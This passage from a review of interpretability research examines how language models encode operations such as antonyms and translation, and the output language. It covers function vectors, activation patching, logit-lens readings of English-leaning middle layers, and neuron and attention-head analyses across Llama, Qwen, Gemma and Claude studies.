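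This shows that the models use something along that direction when they score possible translations. It is weaker evidence about translation itself, because the measure is again a word's rank, apparently taken from the same bare prompts, which don't ask for a translation. The benchmark results also need a control, because deleting one of the thousands of directions in a residual stream may leave most benchmark scores unchanged whatever that direction contains. Deleting the antonym vector's direction and measuring the effect on translations would better test whether the damage is specific.

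### Selecting heads by effect or by similarity

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the vector for one operation stays the same when the language or layout of the prompt changes. They studied seven operations, including antonyms, translation and the past tense, in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5. Each operation appeared in three kinds of prompt: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple-choice in English. They call a representation invariant if it depends on the operation and not on the kind of prompt.

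They built two vectors for each operation, each a sum of attention-head outputs at the final token. For the function vector, they chose heads by patching, much as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged each head's score over all three kinds of prompt. For what they call a concept vector, they chose heads only by how the heads' outputs group together, ignoring their effect on the answer. Their "concepts" are relations, such as the one between a word and its antonym, so a concept vector represents an operation, not a meaning like BOOK.

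A head's grouping score is the rank correlation between two lists, each with one entry for every pair of prompts. The first list contains the cosine similarity between the head's outputs on the two prompts. The second contains a 1 if the prompts share an operation and a 0 if they don't. The table shows the calculation for two invented heads and four prompts.

| Pair of prompts | Same operation? | Similarity, head X | Similarity, head Y |
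|---|---|---|---|
| English antonyms, French antonyms | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| English past tense, French past tense | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| English antonyms, English past tense | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| French antonyms, French past tense | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| English antonyms, French past tense | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| French antonyms, English past tense | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **0.00** |

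Head X writes similar vectors for antonyms in English and French, so the procedure would select it. Head Y mainly distinguishes the two languages, so the procedure would leave it out, even if the model needed it to answer in French.

In the real models, the two methods identified almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. In every model, the two scores' top-five lists shared no heads, and their top-20 lists shared between zero and four.

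The function vectors were not invariant to question format, since the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same operation were nearly orthogonal. This was true even for three heads in Llama 70B that ranked in the top ten for every kind of prompt, which is another case of shared heads that write different vectors. The English and French vectors for antonyms both came from open-ended prompts, so this result doesn't mean that they were orthogonal to each other.

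A patching experiment suggests that attention heads' outputs on French and English prompts have much in common. In Llama 70B, Opiełka and colleagues took heads' average outputs from French prompts and patched them into corrupted English prompts. Patching the best head raised the probability of the correct English answer by 0.41 on average, and four of the top five heads were the usual function-vector heads. Any information about French in these outputs did not prevent the model from answering in English when the surrounding prompt was in English.

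### French answers from Spanish vectors

To see what the vectors encode besides the operation, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with conflicting demonstrations, three of one operation followed by two English-to-French translations, and then an English query. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate. For the query "salty", Llama 70B assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of French "salé", and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector from each kind of prompt. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

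| Antonym vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French prompts | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried the output language, and the one from multiple-choice prompts carried the bracket that begins an answer in that format. The concept vector conveyed the antonym relation each time and left the answer in English.

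In a variant with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give the Spanish antonym. They seem to strengthen an operation the prompt already shows and leave the choice of language to the context. They had little effect on zero-shot prompts, so they can't replace function vectors.

Opiełka and colleagues then measured how much the function vectors raised the French version of the answer across all the operations. Vectors from French prompts raised it substantially in the two larger models, and vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much. If the Spanish vectors specified Spanish, they should have favoured French much less. They infer that the vectors carry a generic signal for translation or for a foreign language.

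That reading is consistent with the mixture of languages Laiyk and colleagues saw, but this test can't confirm it. The conflicting prompts contained two French answers and no Spanish ones, and the measure covered only French words, so it would have missed a "Spanish" vector raising the Spanish answer even more. The vector might also have raised French partly because the two languages are related and many of their words begin alike. Repeating the test and also scoring Spanish and Japanese answers would distinguish these explanations.

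The language effect was negligible in the two smaller models, but size may not be the only reason. After tuning, the experimenters used five heads in each of the larger models but only one in Llama 8B and three in Qwen 7B, so the smaller models' vectors were less likely to include a head that carries language. The experimenters also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which may exaggerate a component that is weak in normal runs.

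### What shuffled answers leave in place

How experimenters corrupt their prompts may explain part of this pattern. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that in activation patching the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several corrupted prompts when a task has several parts.

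Laiyk and colleagues used only one. Like Todd and colleagues, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations. Every answer is still in French after shuffling, so any head that conveys only that the answer should be in French gets a low score.

Suppose that an invented model has three heads. Head P writes only "translate", head L writes only "French", and head B writes both with equal strength. The corruption determines which heads score well and so what goes into the vector:

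| Corrupted English-to-French prompt | Missing information | High-scoring heads | Sum of their average outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| French answers, shuffled | operation | P and B | 2 × translate + 1 × French |
| Correct answers in mixed languages | output language | L and B | 1 × translate + 2 × French |

With shuffled answers, head B still adds some information about French to the vector, but less than the model normally uses. If heads like B are rare, the vector will contain almost no such information, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's translation signal is language-neutral because the search missed the target language.

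This is an inference from how the procedure works. Nobody has shown that it explains the results of Laiyk and colleagues, who did not vary the corruption. The nearest evidence comes from Lasnier and colleagues, who used unrelated French answers as a corruption, which resembles shuffling the answers. They found translation heads whose vectors transferred between target languages. When they used mixed-language answers instead, they found mostly different heads, and those heads' vectors did not transfer. A direct test would be to repeat the extraction in Gemma, Llama and Tiny Aya with mixed-language demonstrations and check whether French words then gain much more than the others.

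The French antonyms in Llama 70B limit the argument. In Opiełka and colleagues' example of a corrupted prompt, unrelated words replace the inputs and the answers stay the same, so a corrupted French prompt would also keep its language. Yet their function vectors strongly pushed the model towards French. So at least in that model, some of the heads that this kind of search selects must behave like head B.

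In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the instruction with a random string of tokens about as probable as the original, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. The top heads hardly differed between the three, which is a reason to doubt that the choice of corruption matters much. But an unrelated text normally removes both the operation and the output language, so all three replacements would make the same kinds of head score well. None of them isolates the language as mixed-language answers do.

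The heads found with instructions mostly differed from those found with demonstrations and shuffled answers. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in each version of Llama 3.2 3B and only four in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. The different corruptions could explain some of this, since replacing an instruction to translate into French hides the target language, while shuffling French answers does not. But instructions and demonstrations differ in many other ways, and the experiment pooled 50 tasks, few of which involved translation.

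### Emotion labels for sentences in five languages

Vectors for other tasks can also work across languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B name the emotions in sentences, choosing from anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or none. They took vectors from demonstrations in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and tested each vector on all five languages. The table shows some of the results for Qwen when the prompt had an ordinary instruction and no demonstrations. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels and weights each emotion equally.

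| Vector taken from | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

The source language made little difference. For German and Chinese sentences, the English vector did slightly better than the vector from the sentence's own language. The five vectors were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama.

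In a harder version, Xue and colleagues dropped the instruction and listed colours and nations next to the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen scored close to zero on English and Chinese sentences; for example, it labelled one frightened remark "yellow". With a vector from any of the five languages, it scored 45 to 50 on English and 41 to 43 on Chinese. Much of this gain may come from answering with an emotion instead of a colour or nation. When the prompt had five demonstrations, adding a vector from the same language as the demonstrations raised the score in 21 of 25 combinations of languages, often by only a point or two.

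Xue and colleagues chose the heads once, using shuffled answers on an unrelated task of picking a word from a list, so the search didn't favour heads that carry a language. More importantly, only the sentence to be classified changed language in their prompts, while the headings, the list of emotions and the correct labels were always in English. The high similarities therefore partly reflect the shared English template. The transfer shows that these vectors don't depend much on the input language, but it doesn't show how they would affect the output language. If the German prompts had German labels, an English vector might still produce "Angst", or it might switch the answer to "fear".

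## Antonyms in another language: how operation, word and language combine

In translation, the output language changes and the meaning stays the same. Antonym tasks usually do the reverse, asking for a new meaning in the same language. A prompt can also ask for both changes at once:

```
hot → froid
fast → lent
big →
```

The right answer is "petit", French for "small". The model has to apply an operation (giving the antonym) to a concept (BIG) and express the result in an output language (French). Every demonstration makes both changes, so the prompt never shows either one alone. The model could get to the answer in three ways:

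```
antonym first:       big → small → petit
translation first:   big → grand → petit
direct mapping:      big → petit
```

Every route produces the same output, but the first two pass through an intermediate answer, "small" or "grand", which an experimenter can look for inside the model.

### Looking for the intermediate answer

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 two-step tasks, including antonyms in Spanish, German and French. Their prompts had ten demonstrations with the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer both the operation and the output language. For example, the correct answer to "excessive" in the French task is "insuffisant".

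A model that can do each step separately may still fail when it has to combine them. Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100% of the examples for which it could do every step, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks that included Spanish antonyms, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. Some of these failures may occur because the model doesn't identify the task correctly, since it has to infer both steps at once from pairs like "hot → froid".

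To see how the model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the reciprocal rank of each possible intermediate answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and so on. An example's score is the highest value at any layer, so if "small" ranks 2nd at its best layer, the example scores 0.5. They analyzed only examples in which the model could do both the individual steps and the combination.

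In the Spanish task, the English antonym rose to a clear peak after the query word and before the Spanish answer, and nearly every example showed an intermediate answer. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, however, the director's name was undetectable in almost every example. Over all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so few were borderline. The strength of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22), which suggests that models can use the direct route successfully.

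These results favour the antonym-first route for "petit", but the lens could show "small" for two reasons. The model may produce the English word and then translate it. Or it may turn the concept BIG into the concept SMALL, which the lens displays in English because the model's middle layers are biased towards English, as Wendler and colleagues suspected. In that case the model doesn't need to translate a word, only to express SMALL in the output language, as Dumas and colleagues propose for ordinary translation. French queries with German answers would help to separate these cases, because an English "small" would then belong to neither language in the prompt.

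The same English bias could hide the translation-first route if the lens shows "grand" less readily than "small". Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method, which patches a state into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. They also report that interventions on the intermediate answers support the lens readings. Neither check rules out the possibility that the state represents a concept that both methods express in English.

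### What predicts the direct route

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate answer when a simple geometric relation already links the query to the final answer. To measure this, they looked for a single vector t that would work for every pair in a task:

```
output vector of "petit" ≈ input embedding of "big" + t
```

The output vector is the one that the model's output matrix uses to score the first token of the answer. They fitted t on 100 examples and used cosine similarity to measure how well it predicted the rest. The intermediate answer tended to be weaker when the fit was better, with an r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and an average of 0.66 across the models they tested.

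Antonyms are a bad match for a fixed vector, for much the same reason that Todd and colleagues gave for antonyms within English. Suppose that t worked in both directions:

```
big   + t = petit
small + t = grand
so big - small = petit - grand
```

The step from "small" to "big" among the inputs would have to equal the step from "grand" to "petit" among the outputs, which goes from large to small. No t can satisfy this if the input and output spaces arrange words for size in a similar way. The two spaces don't have to share coordinates, so this isn't a proof, but it would explain why antonym tasks need an intermediate step.

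The correlation is fairly weak evidence. It covers only 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, because the other six had too few usable examples, and three of the 12 are antonym tasks that differ only in the output language. The measure could also partly reflect how similar a task's answers are. Birth years, for example, begin with similar number tokens, so one vector may fit them well regardless of the film.

### Adding and subtracting function vectors

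If a model represents "antonym" and "French" separately, an experimenter might be able to build the combined task by adding two function vectors. A plain sum could contain conflicting parts, however. The English antonym vector may also specify English, and the English-to-French vector may also specify that the meaning should stay the same. In principle, subtracting a vector for copying English words would remove both:

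```
  English antonyms     antonym       + English
+ English to French    same meaning  + French
- English copying      same meaning  + English
= French antonyms      antonym       + French
```

Todd and colleagues tested this kind of arithmetic on a different combination, selecting a word from a list and then transforming it. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task "last capital" has the answer "Paris". They built its vector from three others:

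```
v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) - v(first, copy)
```

They added this vector to zero-shot prompts and compared it with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, the extracted vector, and the constructed vector, in that order.

| Task on the last word | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
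| Capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| French translation | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

The construction worked very well for capitals in GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, but in Llama 2 13B it did only about half as well as the extracted vector. For translation, its score never exceeded 0.17. The arithmetic may not be the cause, because the extracted translation vectors also did badly.

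Todd and colleagues suggest that these combinations may work because selecting a word and transforming it are different parts of a task, with separate mechanisms. Giving an antonym and translating are both transformations, so even the success with capitals doesn't show that those two would combine. A single vector can evidently encode both the operation and the language, since the antonym vector that Opiełka and colleagues extracted from French prompts pushed Llama 70B towards French antonyms, but they didn't make that vector by combining two others.

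### Adding two trained vectors

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, directly tested the sum of an antonym vector and a French translation vector. They optimized each vector instead of extracting it from the model's normal activity. The goal was to make the correct answers as likely as possible when the vector was added to the last token's attention-head activations at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. They had only ten training pairs for each vector, so they penalized large entries and the use of many heads to limit overfitting.

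For the combined tasks, they either added the two separate vectors or trained a new vector on ten examples of the combination. They scored the answers by exact match with the listed word and by asking GPT-4 whether each answer was acceptable. Both scores appear below, exact match first.

| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combination |
|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
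| German antonym | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| French synonym | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| German synonym | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.98 |

The synonym results provide little evidence about composition. A synonym of "big" is "large", and the French "grand" translates both, so a model could often be right by translating the query without using the synonym vector. That may be why the French synonym sum scored higher than the synonym vector, which reached an exact match of only 0.35 on its own English task.

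Antonyms are a better test, because just translating "big" into French gives "grand", which is the wrong answer. On its own, the French translation vector scored 0.80 by exact match, and the antonym vector scored 0.51. If the two worked independently, adding the vectors together should score about 0.41 on French antonyms, the product of the separate scores. The combined vector scored 0.32 for French, and 0.24 for German, where the product is 0.32. So the later layers could often use both vectors at once, though with some interference. These scores are quite uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.14 for the combined French vector.

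The trained vector's score of 0.55 shows that a better vector for French antonyms than the sum exists at the same layer. The sum may score lower partly because "same meaning" conflicts with "antonym" and Nguyen and colleagues didn't subtract a copying vector. The comparison also favours the trained vector, which had ten examples of the combined task while the sum had none.

Their comparisons with other methods are less informative. Ordinary prompts with ten demonstrations scored zero by exact match on both English-to-French translation and antonyms. Similar models do well on these tasks in other studies, so the format or scoring probably put the prompts at a disadvantage. The success of these sums shows what later layers can respond to, but not that the model forms such vectors itself, because optimization can find any vector that produces the right answers.

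### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, answers particular prompts. The antonym prompts ask for the "opposite of small" in several languages, so the model doesn't need to infer the task from demonstrations. This difference could matter, because Davidson and colleagues found that models use largely different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations.

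Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement is made of 30 million features, which often correspond to recognizable ideas such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped related ones. They then changed those groups in the original model to see whether the output changed as expected.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" introduces its method by asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. Similarly, a model could get from "big" to "petit" both through "small"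 and directly in the same run, so finding an intermediate answer doesn't rule out a direct mapping.

Anthropic reports in a summary for general readers that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active when prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The researchers also swapped the features for the operation, the word and the language. The table shows what clean swaps should produce if the original prompt is in English.

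| Part replaced | Replacement | Expected kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | "big" |
| Operation | antonym → synonym | "little" |
| Word | small → hot | "cold" |
| Output language | English → French | "grand" |

According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, all three kinds of swap worked well. The language swap is closest to the example of "big" and "petit", because it keeps the operation and the English query and changes only the language of the answer. If the three parts can change independently, the model doesn't need a separate antonym mechanism for each language.

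The review also mentions that some changes took effect only at about four times a feature's activation. An intervention this strong can control the output without reproducing what the model normally does, as with the enlarged function vectors that Shih and colleagues examined. In the capitals example, Lindsey and colleagues also needed stronger injections when the new features didn't represent a US state, and they suggest that such features fit the original circuit less naturally.

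The replacement model also doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so the researchers fill each gap with an error term they can't interpret. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from these successes. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as fixed. Researchers can use it to trace the information that attention moves to the final token, but not to explain why a head attended to the word that indicates French.

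Some of the intervention results are also true by construction. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure holds features before a chosen layer at values the experimenter sets, so direct effects among these features have to agree with the traced circuit. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. By that standard, answers in the expected language are better evidence than a diagram in which language features feed into the answer.

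### Individual neurons for size, heat and language

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller, open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a replacement model. They traced the contributions of the MLP neurons themselves. They used 54 prompts, combining nine languages with six adjectives (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold), to ask for each adjective's opposite, as in "What is the opposite of big?"

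They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer by multiplying its activation by a gradient, then checked whether this contribution separated prompts with a given property from the rest. For example, let A+ be a neuron's contribution on a random French prompt and A- its contribution on a random prompt in another language:

```
score for French = P( A+ > A- )
```

A score of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish French, while 1 or 0 means it separates the two groups perfectly. Arora and colleagues looked more closely at neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

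Hundreds of neurons distinguished languages, and tens distinguished particular words or the scale they belong to, such as size or temperature. The scale neurons were all in the middle layers, while the language neurons were spread throughout the model, mostly in the last few layers. One neuron in layer 16 separated all nine prompts about "hot" from the other 45, and one in layer 14 did the same for the 18 prompts about size. The same neurons contributed in all nine languages, which supports the idea that concepts are shared across languages.

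A neuron that separates the prompts about one word from the rest may represent the answer rather than the word in the question. Every question about "big" has an answer that means "small", so a neuron for either meaning could separate the same prompts. A neuron in layer 27 separated the "big" prompts perfectly, but its automatically generated description is about phrases for small things. It may represent the concept of the answer, which later layers would still have to turn into a word such as "small" or "petit".

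Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language. One neuron in the last layer contributed about 24% on average to answers on Hindi prompts and nothing on others, but it could help produce Hindi words after other parts of the model have determined the language. The prompts can't separate these two roles well, because the question, the adjective and the answer are always in the same language. A neuron that is active on French prompts might be responding to the French question, and might have no effect when the question is in English and the answer is in French.

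They also found no neuron that represented the antonym relation in general. In their version of the capitals task, however, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 prompts. Their failure to find a general antonym neuron does not necessarily conflict with Claude's shared features for oppositeness, because one feature can combine the activity of many neurons, and the two studies examined different models.

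Another possibility is that the MLPs don't need to hold the operation in one place. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector consists of attention-head outputs, which the neuron search didn't score. The MLPs might then use the neurons for size or temperature to find the opposite end of the scale. That could work for "big" and "hot", but it's unclear how it would work for antonyms that don't lie on such a familiar scale, like "bogus" and "authentic" in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks.

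## Late layers: from a concept to a word in the requested language

In several of the experiments so far, the final token's state specifies a concept, such as BOOK, and an output language, such as Italian, before it specifies the word "libro". The last layers then produce the word. Just before they do, the logit lens often shows an English word, even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Wendler and colleagues described this pattern in a 2024 study of whether Llama 2 uses English as an internal intermediate language.

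### English words in the middle of Llama 2

They tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the training data, and Chinese only 0.13%. For the main tests, they chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them read the probability of both versions directly from the logit lens at the final token. They used three kinds of prompt:

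- **Translation:** four demonstrations translate words into Chinese from French, German or Russian, and the query is a fifth word, such as French "fleur" (flower).
- **Repetition:** the layout is the same, but both sides are in Chinese, so the model only has to copy the query.
- **Cloze:** the model fills in the missing word of a Chinese sentence after two demonstrations. In the English version of one, the missing word is "ball", and the sentence mentions soccer and basketball.

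The translation and cloze prompts showed the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither "flower" nor "花", the Chinese word for it, had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" rose sharply and then declined. "花" grew slowly, overtook "flower" and rose steeply in the last five layers.

On the repetition prompts, the Chinese word rose together with the English one. When the model copied French, German or Russian words, English usually still rose first, though less clearly than in translation. English seems odd in a copying task, but Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to process the words' meaning to recognize that the task is copying. They also suspect that tokenization matters, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

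The logit lens is blind to any part of a state that lies at right angles to the output vectors, which the model uses to score tokens. To estimate how much of a state h the lens can see, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy E:

```
            average squared cosine between h and the output vectors
E(h)²  =  -----------------------------------------------------------
            average squared cosine among the output vectors
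```

A value of 1 would mean that the state is as close to the output vectors as they are to each other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they combined this measure with the entropy of the lens's prediction, which is high when the lens favours no particular token. They distinguish three phases in translation into Chinese:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured language | Proposed interpretation |
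|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | about 20% | none | The model builds up a representation of the input |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | about 20% | English | The state represents a concept |
| 71 to 80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese | The model turns the concept into a word |

### English words or English-leaning concepts

Like "small" in the antonym experiments, "flower" in the middle phase could be an English word that the model then translates, or it could reflect a shared concept, FLOWER, that lies closer to the output vector of "flower" than to that of "花". Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation and attribute the closeness to the amount of English in the training data. On this view, English is an intermediate language only in the sense that the model's concepts tend to lie closer to the output vectors of English words.

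The low token energy in the middle phase fits this view, since most of the state lies in directions that don't help to score any word. But a model that had already found the word "flower" would also need to keep other information, including the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, so its token energy could be low too. Averaging a concept over several languages, as Dumas and colleagues did, doesn't settle whether this view is correct either.

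The explanations would differ most clearly for ambiguous English words. French "printemps" (the season) and "ressort" (the coil) can both translate to "spring", so a model that kept only the English word would confuse them, while one that used concepts would not. The more recent studies test other differences.

If a model translates through a concept space, words in languages other than English and the target language should also become more likely. A model that simply passed through the English word would have no reason to favour, for example, the Finnish one. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which used the logit lens to follow translation through a model's training, found that words in other languages do become more likely. English words rose the most, followed by words in languages that share the target's script and then by words in languages with a different script. This is only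 modest evidence for a concept space, however, because translations of a word may have similar output vectors. A state that represented the English word "flower" would then raise the scores of its translations too.

Another question is whether a shared space requires English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the data. They trained another model without any English, on equal parts of the other four languages. They then decomposed the MLPs into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude, and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

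```
H(f) = - Σ p_l log p_l
```

Here p_l is language l's share of the text sequences in which feature f is active. After rescaling, a feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all languages scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features can develop without English.

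This result doesn't show that the shared space is neutral in a model trained mostly on English. The score measures which texts activate a feature, but the dispute is about where the resulting states lie. A feature can be equally active in all five languages and still push the state towards English output vectors.

Studies of models with more balanced training data suggest that the English phase weakens but doesn't disappear. *OpenSeal* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese cloze task, one trained on parallel texts alone and the other on broader multilingual data. English was dominant around layer 24 in both, but the model trained on broader data switched to Chinese earlier and more abruptly. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that target-language tokens appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30 of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. In Aya Expanse, which has more multilingual training,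 they were weakly present throughout, but English tokens were also present in nearly all layers. These results fit both explanations, because more English data could lead a model either to translate through English words or to form concepts that are biased towards them.

A state can also make the model write in English without containing an English version of the answer. Qian and Scherrer's patches switched Gemma 3 4B's output to English before they transferred any content, and a steering vector also switched it to English. The vector was the average final-token state on into-English prompts minus the average on prompts in the poorly translated direction, so it contained no information about the sentence to be translated. At layer 16, the vector raised the output's overlap with the English reference translation by 29.4 points on chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100. A patch from the same sentence's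 into-English prompt raised it by 28.5 points.

This may also be relevant to Llama 2, where Wendler and colleagues noticed that states in the middle phase seemed to favour English tokens in general, as well as the translation of the answer. If a state combined a shared concept with a general signal for English, the lens would decode it as an English word.

### How far the lens can be trusted

Some researchers fit a lens to the model first, to correct for the difference between intermediate and final states. The language of the texts used for fitting can affect which language appears in the lens's output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested a lens that uses sample texts to estimate how later layers respond to changes in a state. In Ministral 3 8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese texts gave different top tokens for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on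 different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10%. On 39 of 80 prompts in a Qwen model, the English-fitted lens favoured Latin script and the Chinese-fitted lens favoured Chinese script. This happened less often when the lenses were fitted on more texts.

The ordinary logit lens isn't fitted to any texts, so this problem doesn't affect it directly. Wendler and colleagues chose it over the tuned lens, which is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, because that training could make an English intermediate state read as Chinese. The same issue affects *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), which used the tuned lens to study answers in the wrong language. When models answered in the correct language, target-language tokens overtook English ones in the last few layers. When they wrongly answered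 in English, English tokens stayed dominant. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because a lens trained to predict the final output should show English when the output is English.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found a similar late divergence with the ordinary lens, at the first token of a model's written reasoning. The curves for Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese, were similar through most layers, but in the last few, Swallow's moved towards English and CAT-Thinking's towards other languages.

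### Concepts that come from an image

In a translation prompt, an English word in the middle layers could be a translation of the source word. A question about an image avoids this problem because there is no source word to translate. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text and whose language part has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each. Most of the paper is about how the model decides which part of an image to describe next, but two of the tasks show how it chooses the language of the answer.

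In the first task, the image contains coloured shapes, and the question is "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. The second task uses 16 kinds of drawn object instead of four shapes. Without any intervention, the model gave the right answer in the question's language in 100% of cases on the first task and 99% on the second. The prompts had no demonstrations or language label, so the model had to infer the language from the question, as in the experiments on factual recall.

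Gandikota and colleagues had identified 32 "gaze heads" that read the relevant part of the image. They added up these heads' outputs and compared the sums between runs. The cosine similarity was 0.95 when only the question language differed and 0.50 when only the image differed. When they patched in the outputs from a run with a different image and question language, the model named the other image's shape in 82% of cases and never changed its language. These heads were less effective in the object task, but another set of 32 heads transferred the object in 86.1% of cases, again without changing the language.

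The heads' output therefore represents the concept largely independently of the question's language. Under the logit lens, however, the top word for German questions was always the English name of the shape. For French questions, it was English for 84.2% of images and Chinese for the rest. Since there is no source word to translate, this supports the idea of a shared concept space that is biased towards certain languages, and suggests that the bias isn't always towards English.

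### Heads supply the language and MLPs write the word

To find the heads that add the language, Gandikota and colleagues used pairs of runs that differed in both image and language. For example, the source run might contain a French question about a square, and the target run a German question about a circle. Without a patch, the target run's answer is "Kreis". A patch that transfers only the language should change it to "cercle", a word that neither run would otherwise produce. They patched each head separately and kept the 16 that most increased the score of this word. These language heads are in layers 19 to 35, and 10 of the 16 were the same in both tasks.

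They then patched all 16 heads together, sometimes while holding other components at their outputs from the unpatched target run. The table gives the share of answers that named the target's concept in the source's language.

| Intervention | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads patched at every generated token | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Language heads patched at the first generated token only | 90.7% | 78.4% |
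| Language heads patched, MLPs in layers 33 to 35 held fixed | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Language heads patched, MLPs in layers 28 to 32 held fixed | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Language heads patched, other heads in layers 33 to 35 held fixed | 91.3% | 79.7% |

Patching random heads changed the language in at most 0.5% of cases. Holding the last three MLPs fixed removed nearly all of the language heads' influence, while holding the other late heads fixed made little difference. Gandikota and colleagues propose that the gaze heads supply the concept, the language heads add the language, and the late MLPs combine them into a word.

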